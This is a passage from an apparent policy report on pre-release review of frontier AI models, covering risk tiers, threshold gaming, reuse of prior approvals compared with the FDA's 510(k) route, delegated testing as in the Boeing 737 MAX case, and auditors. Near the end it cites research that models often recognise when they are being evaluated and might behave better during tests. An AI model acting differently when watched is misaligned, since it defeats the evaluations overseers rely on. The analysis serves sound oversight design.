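The developer may reply that a rival has already published an equally capable model. This is a serious argument, since a 37-day delay gives little protection if criminals can download an equivalent today. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly blocks this argument by excluding public information from catastrophic risk only if people can find it somewhere other than in a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Without such a limit, developers could use one careless release to justify another. In the sample scheme,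 the developer could use the rival's model as evidence at the decision, but it would still have to show that its own model adds nothing important.

A third developer might build a model more capable than anything on sale and use it only for its own research. A review required only before public release would miss this model, and Brundage argues that audits should cover such models too. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the verification organisation would assess how very large developers use their models internally, and large developers would send the government summaries, normally every three months. A developer in the lowest tier would not have to report regularly on a model it never released. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal deployment would close that gap for the developers it covers.

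The sample scheme puts this model in deep review but drops the tests of public misuse. Reviewers would check who in the company can use it, what it can do without a person's approval, and whether anyone could steal it. Deciding when internal use begins is hard because the developer has to run the model to test it. A workable rule is that internal use begins when staff first use the model for anything other than studying it. Some companies would surely interpret "studying" too broadly, so inspectors would need to see the usage records.

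### Building to fall just below a line

Each tier adds a threshold that lawyers can dispute. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI and found that they largely agree on what developers should do but disagree on which models and developers to cover. It warns that such seemingly small details have often held up legislation. Developers may also design models to fall just below a threshold. A similar pattern appears in France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees and unusually many firms have 49.

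The incentive depends on how much the burden jumps at the line. In the sample scheme, moving from standard to deep review adds 23 days, which would cost $230 million at the invented daily rate. More tiers would make each jump smaller but create more lines to argue about. The regulator could instead add days gradually as expected harm rises. With the same figures, each doubling of harm justifies about seven more days, though nobody can estimate harm precisely enough to apply that rule without much argument.

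Developers' efforts to stay below a review threshold can improve safety if the threshold measures dangerous abilities. For example, a developer might avoid deep review by removing its model's knowledge of viruses, which is what the regulator wants. But delaying a contract to keep revenue under $5 billion makes nobody safer. This is a strong reason to base review tiers on dangerous abilities, even though they are harder to measure than revenue.

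Some developers will still keep the ability and hide it from the test. Officials can deter this with random deep checks. If the developer can switch a model off, officials can check it after release, so honest developers lose no time. Models with open weights need their checks before release because the developer can't switch them off afterward. Suppose officials check one standard-tier model in four and always detect cheating. To deter it, the penalty must then exceed $920 million, four times the $230 million that a cheat saves. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum for an ordinary violation in the July FRONTIER bill, would take two and a half years to reach that sum. Sending the company's next four models to deep review would also cost it about $920 million.

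Officials also need a way to move a model up when its tier proves too low. The European Commission can already designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. By contrast, under the July FRONTIER bill, officials would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, even if better algorithms made a lower compute threshold necessary. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to frontier developers in any tier, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has no intermediate step for a model that needs closer review.

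The power to move a product into a higher risk class is useful only if regulators can use it quickly. In 2011 the FDA warned that serious complications were not rare with a surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. It moved the mesh from Class II to Class III in 2016 and ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it in 2019. A response that took eight years would come too late for most AI models, because few stay on sale that long.

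Tier changes could be made faster by following the procedure for emergency orders in FRONTIER. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days, a final one requires a written finding, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. Officials could move a model to deep review immediately and return it to its old tier if they couldn't support their reasons in time. Developers could plan for sudden moves more easily if the regulator published the possible grounds in advance, such as a bad result in a random check or a new technique that makes the model more capable after release.

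## Reusing earlier approvals for updates, similar models and trusted developers

Many new models are variations on older ones. For example, a developer may retrain a model to fix a fault or sell a smaller, cheaper version of it. A regulator that reviews each variation from scratch will repeat many tests whose results it could have predicted. It can instead rely on an earlier finding, accepting it in place of some new tests. If the finding concerns an earlier model, that model is called the reference model. Reliance can remove much of the cost of a review, but a mistake in the original finding then affects every later review that relies on it.

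A regulator might rely on an earlier finding in four situations:

- A developer updates an approved model, and the regulator assumes that the changes do not make it more dangerous.
- A developer submits a new model that resembles an approved one, and the regulator assumes that the differences do not matter.
- The regulator has examined a developer as a whole, and assumes that its good methods will produce safe models.
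- A body in another country has tested the model, and the regulator assumes that it looked for the same dangers and looked hard enough.

The FDA has relied on similarity between products since 1976, when Congress began requiring review of medical devices before sale. Its experience shows how such a system can go wrong over decades.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the market through the 510(k) route. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling and shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Under the definition of substantial equivalence that Congress adopted in 1990, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs significantly, the maker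 must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions about safety.

The Institute of Medicine's committee found the route generally cheaper and faster than full approval, for both companies and the FDA. About a third of the devices entering the market used it, while only 1% went through full approval and most of the rest needed no review.

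But the FDA had never individually assessed the original predicates, which were devices already on sale before 1976. Expert panels had sorted types of device into risk classes without checking whether each product worked or was safe. A clearance therefore showed only that a new device was as good as an older one, which might never have been tested. The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the route could not become a real safety review as long as makers could compare their devices with any previously cleared one. It recommended replacing the route, although it saw no public-health crisis and accepted that long clinical use gave some confidence in the old devices.

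Since 1990, a maker has also been able to choose a predicate that was itself cleared by comparison. This allows long chains in which each device resembles the one before it but the last has little in common with the first. *Left to Their Own Devices* calls this "predicate creep" and gives an example. In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that identifies where a cancer started, by comparison with software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. The FDA had cleared that software by comparison with a 1995 kit that screens for illegal drugs. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, but evidence that the drug test works does not show that the cancer test does.

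Long chains of predicates are common for some products. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but tracing the chain back through earlier predicates gave a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

Requiring the same intended use was supposed to limit such drift. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the FDA never defined the term clearly and let applicants interpret it loosely, so some won clearance for greatly altered or even novel devices. The requirement would be weaker still for frontier models, which would all pass because they are all meant for general use.

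### Predicates with known faults

The strongest evidence against the 510(k) route concerns predicates that had already been recalled. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined all 156 devices cleared by this route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Later devices that relied on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

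Makers can do this because of a gap in the law. A device that the FDA has removed from the market cannot serve as a predicate, but one that its maker withdrew still can, a researcher told Yale Daily News (2023).

A larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, 11.4% had a Class I or the less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. The rate was about nine percentage points higher for the few devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. It was slightly lower for devices whose newest predicate was older, perhaps because there had been more time to discover faults in older devices. These associations may not be causal, because some kinds of device are hard to make well, so both old and new versions tend to fail.

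It is harder to say whether full reviews would have prevented these recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of the 113 gravest recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared by the 510(k) route. However, such devices outnumber fully approved ones by about 30 to one. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that fully approved devices were recalled more often, at 32.0% within nine years against 12.6% for 510(k) devices. The devices that need full approval, such as pacemakers, are riskier to begin with, so their higher recall rate doesn't mean that full approval is harmful.

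Full approval also misses many problems. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that more than a third of the high-risk treatment devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, and that hardly anything in the evidence submitted beforehand predicted which ones. An AI regulator should therefore expect some of its reference models to turn out worse than they looked. It needs a list of the later models that relied on each reference model, so that it can recheck those models when a fault appears in the original.

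Another safeguard is to let approvals by comparison expire. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 medical devices that use AI, and half of the recalls came within 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that most recalls involved products without clinical validation, and suggests letting clearances lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. For a frontier model, such data could come from monitoring misuse during the first months after release.

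### Five updates of 10%

Suppose a regulator has fully reviewed a model and its developer then releases five updates, each 10% more capable than the version before it by some measure of dangerous ability. The regulator requires a new full review only when the gain exceeds 15%, and otherwise does a short check.

If the regulator compares each update with the previous version, it sees a gain of 10% every time and never does a full review. But the gains multiply, so the fifth update is 61% more capable than the model the regulator reviewed (1.1⁵ = 1.61). A developer that knew the limit could make five updates of 14% each and reach a gain of 93%.

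The results are different if the regulator compares each update with the last fully reviewed model:

| Update | Ability (original = 100) | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully reviewed model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% | Short check |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% | Full review |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 10% | Short check |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 21% | Full review |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 10% | Short check |

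Any update that is more than 15% ahead of the latest model that testers have examined thoroughly now needs a full review before release. After update 2, later updates can be compared with it instead of the original model, because testers have examined it just as thoroughly. The regulator still saves time. If a full review takes 14 days and a short check takes two, the five updates need 34 days of review instead of 70. At the $10 million a day assumed in earlier examples, this saves $360 million.

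Small gains are also hard to measure when each update is compared with the previous version. If the original model answers 50 of 100 test questions correctly, an update that is 10% better would answer about 55. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about seven points, so a developer could honestly report no clear improvement. The regulator would need nearly 800 questions to distinguish a five-point difference from chance. After five such updates, however, the score would be about 80, and a 30-point gain over the original is too large to attribute to chance.

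A limit on the total gain is not enough, because a small improvement in skill can make a model much more dangerous. Suppose that making a weapon takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 85% of the time. It completes all 20 only 4% of the time. If its reliability at each step rises by a tenth, to 93.5%, it completes the whole task 26% of the time. An update should therefore also get a full review if it moves the model into a higher risk tier, however small the gain.

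The regulator must also be able to run new tests on the old model. Once a test is too easy, two models that both score 99% on it may have very different abilities. The developer should keep a working copy of each reference model so that testers can give it and the new model the same harder test.

### Changes approved in advance

The maker of a medical device can also ask the FDA to approve future changes before making them. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and it is especially useful for devices that use AI, because their makers often retrain them. The maker describes the changes, explains how it will test them and what results would count as a pass, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might retrain it for a new type of scanner,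 as long as its accuracy stayed above an agreed level.

To guard against drift, the law also requires another company that wants to use the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, rather than one the maker later changed under the plan.

A plan for a frontier model could cover corrections of factual errors, new languages and faster answers. The developer would run agreed tests for dangerous abilities on each update and release it immediately if the results stayed within set limits. In the example above, this would remove the wait for the three short checks. The regulator could repeat some of the tests later to check the developer's results.

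The plan should exclude changes that might add abilities the agreed tests would miss, such as giving the model new tools or letting it reason for much longer. This makes a plan less useful for frontier models than for stroke detectors, because the most valuable updates to frontier models often add new abilities. The savings would come mainly from routine maintenance.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the European Union

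The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets frontier AI developers skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The comparison is separate for each major risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a model can qualify for one and not for another.

A new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

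The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. The developer must also know the reference model in detail. This is easy for its own models, but for a rival's model it would need everything required for a full assessment, including the weights.

A qualifying model does not need testing by independent outside evaluators, which the Code otherwise requires before release. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so skipping these tests could save about a month if they would have delayed the release. The developer also does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every major risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

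The rule suits families of models. The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. This saves work with little loss of protection, since a weaker model with similar safeguards is unlikely to be more dangerous.

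The rule resembles the 510(k) route in two respects. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the full assessment, just as devices from before 1976 could. This matters less for AI than for devices, because a new model qualifies only if it is no more capable than its reference, and few frontier developers want to release a model no better than those of mid-2025.

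The other worry is that a model excused from part of the assessment could serve as the reference for the next model. The Code appears to rule this out, because it requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. But a developer could argue that a model completes the assessment even if it uses an exemption that the Code allows. If that argument succeeded, small gains could build up from one model to the next, as in the five updates above. Adding a sentence to the Code that limits references to models that used no exemption would prevent this.

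If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives developers six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it, or to complete the parts of the assessment they skipped. That is a long time for a model on public sale, although developers must reassess a model sooner if the case for its safety has been seriously undermined.

The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it in its report, and no official has to agree before release. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. In an approval system, the regulator should check the comparison before release. This would take much less time than a full review, because the developer would already have run the benchmarks and written down its reasons.

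### Services built on filed models in China

China relies on earlier filings for services built on somebody else's model. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the service directly uses a model that has already been filed, the company can instead register it with the agency's local office. The agency counted 238 new filings and 105 registrations in 2024.

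This avoids testing the same model again for every shop assistant or homework helper built on it, since the regulator already knows what the model does and the company has not retrained it. But a service can still make a model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, such as laboratory equipment or programs for scanning networks. The filing tests also focus on illegal and politically sensitive content, so they provide little evidence about whether a registered service could help with weapons or hacking. A regulator concerned with those dangers could offer a similar lighter procedure to services that leave the model unchanged and add only tools that reviewers have already tested with it.

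### Regulating the developer instead of each model

All these rules require someone to decide when a model has changed enough to count as new. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should avoid this question by covering large developers rather than particular models. For example, the law could apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

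One of their reasons is that developers create models by adjusting and combining older ones, so any legal definition of a new model will catch trivial changes or miss important ones. Another is that some dangers do not come from a single model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or a capable model without dangerous knowledge might work with a weaker one that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

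Under their approach, a developer would regularly report the abilities it had discovered in its models and the precautions it had taken. It would also report any major decision likely to make a model substantially more capable, even if the result was not called a new model. This is a good way to keep officials informed between releases, but someone must still decide which gains are substantial. A developer could treat each of five successive 10% gains as minor, so gains would need to be measured against a fixed model.

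Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that a rule for the biggest spenders would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if such abilities became widespread. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. They do not propose lighter reviews for developers with a good record, an idea that has been tried with medical software.

### The FDA's trial of trusted companies

In 2017 the FDA began a pilot to test whether examining a software company could replace part of the review of each product. The agency would assess the company's methods and its "culture of quality", using measures such as complaints, defects and security problems. A company that did well would get shorter reviews, and the FDA would monitor its products after release.

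The pilot ended in September 2022 without producing a working system. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) attributes this mainly to legal limits. Only nine companies took part, because asking ten or more for the same information would have required separate approval under a law on government paperwork. The FDA also limited formal use of the new approach to one route for new types of device, so it had few products to study. It could not require companies to provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. The agency concluded that the approach was not practical without new legislation.

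Some of the findings would apply even under a better law. The FDA re-reviewed past applications, using a summary of the company appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. Brief summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen the appraisals. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report they could examine themselves. The FDA had also started the appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions.

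The FDA found that appraising the company could not replace checks of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify a group of even low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough. The pilot was far too small to compare companies' safety records, so it does not show that good companies make unsafe products. But it gives no support for approving a frontier model because its developer is trustworthy.

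The FDA still expected appraisals to shorten reviews, because part of every application describes methods that a company uses for all its products. Frontier developers also use some of the same methods for all their models. A regulator could inspect a developer's protection of model weights, incident reporting and control over internal access once a year, then leave them out of each model's review unless something had changed. It would still have to test what each new model can do, because even developers with good methods often learn this only by testing.

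### Findings from other countries

A developer that sells worldwide may eventually face several national reviews. Suppose three governments each need 14 days and spend ten of them on the same tests. If they review the model one after another, the developer waits 42 days. If the second and third governments accept the first one's results for the shared tests, the wait falls to 22 days. If all three also work at the same time, it falls to 14.

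Governments can use each other's evidence and still make their own approval decisions. American and European regulators, for example, rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but decide separately whether to approve a drug. This approach is sensible for AI because countries worry about different dangers and may accept different levels of risk. An American official would learn very little about a model's hacking ability from a Chinese filing, for instance.

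Secrecy makes it hard even to share evidence. A foreign regulator cannot judge the result of a classified American test without knowing what the test contains, and the unpublished American framework left it unclear whether developers may give foreign governments access to their models. Close allies could exchange the tests, while other countries might have to settle for being told which dangers the tests covered and how strong the testers' attacks were.

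Some repetition is also worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 14-day review misses a quarter of dangerous models. Adding a second, fully independent review of the same kind would reduce that to about 6%, whereas a second government that simply accepted the first one's result would still miss 25%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real reviews overlap in what they miss, and it depends on using different methods. European regulators carried out their own assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX before letting it fly again, although the FAA had already cleared it. AI regulators could share the results of routine tests and use the time saved to try attacks that the first country's testers did not.

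## Who does the testing: government, outside auditors or the developer

A regulator can also save time and money by delegating some of the testing to the developer or an outside body. Developers already have the model, the chips and the engineers, so they can usually start sooner than officials. But they also gain the most if the model passes. The risk of relying on them depends on which part of the review the regulator delegates.

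### Running, checking and deciding

A review involves three tasks: running the tests, checking that they were run properly, and deciding whether the developer may release the model. Suppose a trial measures whether a model can help novices make a nerve agent. The developer could recruit the novices and record how far they got. An outside auditor could repeat part of the trial and check whether the developer left any novices out of the results. A government official could then decide based on both reports.

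Running the tests costs the most, so delegating it saves the most. Making the decision takes a few officials a few days, so a government that delegated it would save little and lose its veto. The choice of tester affects more than cost:

| Who runs the tests | Cost and speed | Access to secrets | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Cheapest for the government, and can start before training ends | Complete, with no extra copies of the model | Weakest |
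| An outside auditor | Cheap for the government if the developer pays, but contracts take time | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| The government | Costs public money and may wait for scarce staff | Can use classified tests, but the developer may fear leaks | Strongest against the company, though politicians may interfere |

Checking a sample of tests is cheaper than repeating them all, but a small sample can easily miss faked results. If a developer has faked five results out of 100 and officials repeat ten tests at random, they have only a 42% chance of repeating a faked one. They would need to repeat 45 to have a 95% chance. Sampling works better if officials choose the tests that matter most for safety, or if the penalty for faking is large.

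Repeating a developer's tests also can't reveal a danger the developer never tested for or a late change it never mentioned. An unmentioned change was central to the best-known failure of delegated certification, the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades because it has too few of its own. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

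The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at each manufacturer to check designs on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, it authorises the company itself, which chooses the employees who will act for the FAA. The company still pays these employees, who check designs and test results against the safety rules and can approve many of them in the FAA's name. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it.

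Boeing divided its evidence for the 737 MAX into certification plans, each covering a part of the aircraft. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could tip the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The early design worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. After that change, a single faulty sensor could trigger it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS acted on false readings and repeatedly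 forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed.

### What the inquiries found

The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities similarly concluded in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so nobody there could easily see what the whole system did.

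The House transportation committee's September 2020 report put more weight on conflicts of interest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in that role reported feeling undue pressure.

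In January 2020, by contrast, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary called the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation, with improvements.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA also made a mistake in a decision it had kept. It set the level of pilot training itself and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible. An official who makes the final decision but depends on the company for the facts can be misled just as a delegate can.

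### The reform of 2020

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new employee a large manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and these employees can speak to the FAA directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work faces a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's command. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

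The reform only partly solved the problem of company pay. In February 2024, an expert panel that the Act created reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish employees through salary decisions or by ranking them for layoffs.

The FAA has since used a practical way to check its delegates' work. In 2019 it took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it returned part of that job. Boeing and the FAA now issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so FAA inspectors can compare their findings with what Boeing's staff report.

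An AI regulator could similarly leave familiar tests to developers and run the tests for new kinds of ability itself. It should also require developers to report every change made after testing began. Adding a new tool to a model a week before release may be much like Boeing's late change to MCAS, and the original test results would no longer describe the product on sale.

### Auditors and evaluators in current American plans

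Under the quickest American plan, companies hire their own auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in early December 2026 to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also form an internal monitoring team by then, and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

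The pledges are voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline just by signing a contract. Companies and auditors also have only four weeks between the announcement and that deadline to agree on what the auditors may see, which matters more than the hiring date.

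Advocates of stricter rules doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. In September, twenty organisations signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that asked the Senate to require independent audits and have the government set the safety standards. Illinois already requires annual third-party audits and, according to Brookings, is the first state to do so. The Brookings commentary proposes a federal licence for models that would also rely on third-party audits, with approved auditors carrying them out and a government body issuing the licence.

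The MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals both use independent verification organisations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a licensed organisation could see a developer's unredacted records "at any time", according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then halt the model. The government would still decide whether to halt a model, but outside organisations would do most of the checking.

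Anthropic circulated a draft bill with looser control over the testers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER.

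The lack of a licensing requirement is a weakness. Officials would know who the evaluators are but could not reject incompetent ones or remove those who go easy on clients. The ban on payment by results offers limited protection, because an evaluator that gives bad news can be paid in full and then lose the next contract. Registration would, however, let evaluators start work sooner, which matters because few qualified ones exist. A provisional licence that expired after a year would let them start almost as soon.

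The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could watch training as it happened and examine secret material without taking it off the premises. Schiff, the sponsor of MONITOR, once favoured something similar. In September, he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), but MONITOR, his December bill, relies on verification organisations instead.

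Government evaluators don't have to fear losing a client, but those who spend years in one company may come to see its problems the way its staff do, or may hope for a job there. American bank supervisors rotate the examiners they place in large banks for this reason. Officials as a group can also be too close to an industry. Tech Policy Press made this complaint about an earlier White House plan for a review group that the companies would help design.

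### CAISI's budget

Government testing also needs far more money than Congress has usually provided. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed CAISI the following year. The discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money.

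If a full review costs $5 million, as assumed earlier, $10 million would pay for two reviews a year and $100 million for 20, three fewer than in the early-filter example. CAISI would also have had to license the verification organisations and write standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to block a model, reports funding of £66 million a year and had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025.

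CAISI can do substantial work on a small budget when it chooses which models to test. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built. All seven models were already on sale, so the testing did not delay any releases. A regulator that has to test unreleased models as they arrive needs spare staff for the weeks when several developers finish at once. Otherwise, models will have to wait, and each day of waiting will add to the overhead of approval.

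### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way round the government's shortage of experts. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private companies to act as regulators. Developers would have to buy the services of one. Each regulator would write its own detailed rules and develop its own ways to check compliance. The government would measure whether the regulator's clients achieved the required outcomes, and could withdraw the regulator's licence if they did not.

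Hadfield and Clark argue that governments are too slow and lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves decisions about public safety to people the public did not choose. Competition among private regulators should help because a regulator that found a cheaper test could win clients, provided it still met the government's target. Private regulators could also pay the salaries that AI researchers command.

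Supporters of FRONTIER make a similar case. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls verification organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill would license organisations to judge developers' precautions and would not write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world outcomes.

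That last condition is difficult to meet for catastrophic risks. The government can compare private regulators of car safety by counting their clients' crashes, but it cannot wait for several AI catastrophes before deciding which verifier's licence to withdraw. It would have to judge verifiers by indirect evidence, such as how many deliberately planted faults they find.

Salvador raises three further objections in *Certified Safe*. One is that there may be too few frontier projects to support a market. If six developers each hired one verifier and a verifier needed three clients to cover its costs, only two verifiers could survive, and each would lose a third of its income if one client left. Continuous assessment of whole companies would give verifiers more work than occasional reviews of models, but it would not create more clients.

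Salvador also fears that the regulator would lose the chance to learn. An agency that reviews every model sees the same fault appear at different companies and can improve its tests after each review. Competing verifiers would each see only some of the models, and would have a commercial reason to keep their best methods private. The government could require them to report every serious fault and successful attack to a shared database, which would restore much of the learning but reduce the reward for inventing a better test.

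The third objection is that the secrets are too valuable to share. A frontier model's weights would be worth a great deal to a rival or a foreign government, and each organisation with access gives thieves another target. Brundage suggests letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms, or using AI to summarise documents that auditors may not read directly. On-site access is safer for evidence the decision depends on, because a summary can leave out a crucial detail.

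The strongest evidence about paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied 473 plants. For about half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment alone mattered, but it does show that private auditors can do honest work when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them.

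An AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement at little cost by charging developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself. Brundage recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and wants a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The July version of FRONTIER is milder and would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

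### What software can do

Automation can reduce the cost of testing for all three kinds of tester. With standard test suites, they don't each have to build the same tests. Inspect, a free framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets different testers run the same test with the same settings and records what the model did at each step. A developer can run such a suite overnight on each saved version of a model, and an auditor can read the records without repeating the test.

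A fast test can still give a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found serious faults in widely used tests of AI agents. One test counted an empty reply as a success. Such faults could make a model's performance look up to twice as good as it was, or much worse than it was. Correcting the design of a hacking test cut its overestimate of the models' ability by 33%. Standardisation makes such faults more dangerous, because every reviewer who uses the suite makes the same mistake.

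Models can also often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The model could have behaved better during tests, though this result doesn't show that it did. Reviewers therefore still need people who can invent unfamiliar tests.

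Machine-readable evidence has fewer such problems. The developer would submit each result in a fixed format, with the test settings and a digital fingerprint of the exact model tested. Software could then immediately flag missing results or a fingerprint that did not match the model awaiting release, which would reveal a change made after testing even if nobody at the company mentioned it. In March 2025, the US government began a similar experiment with FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. Suppliers prove many of their security measures through automated checks instead of long written descriptions.

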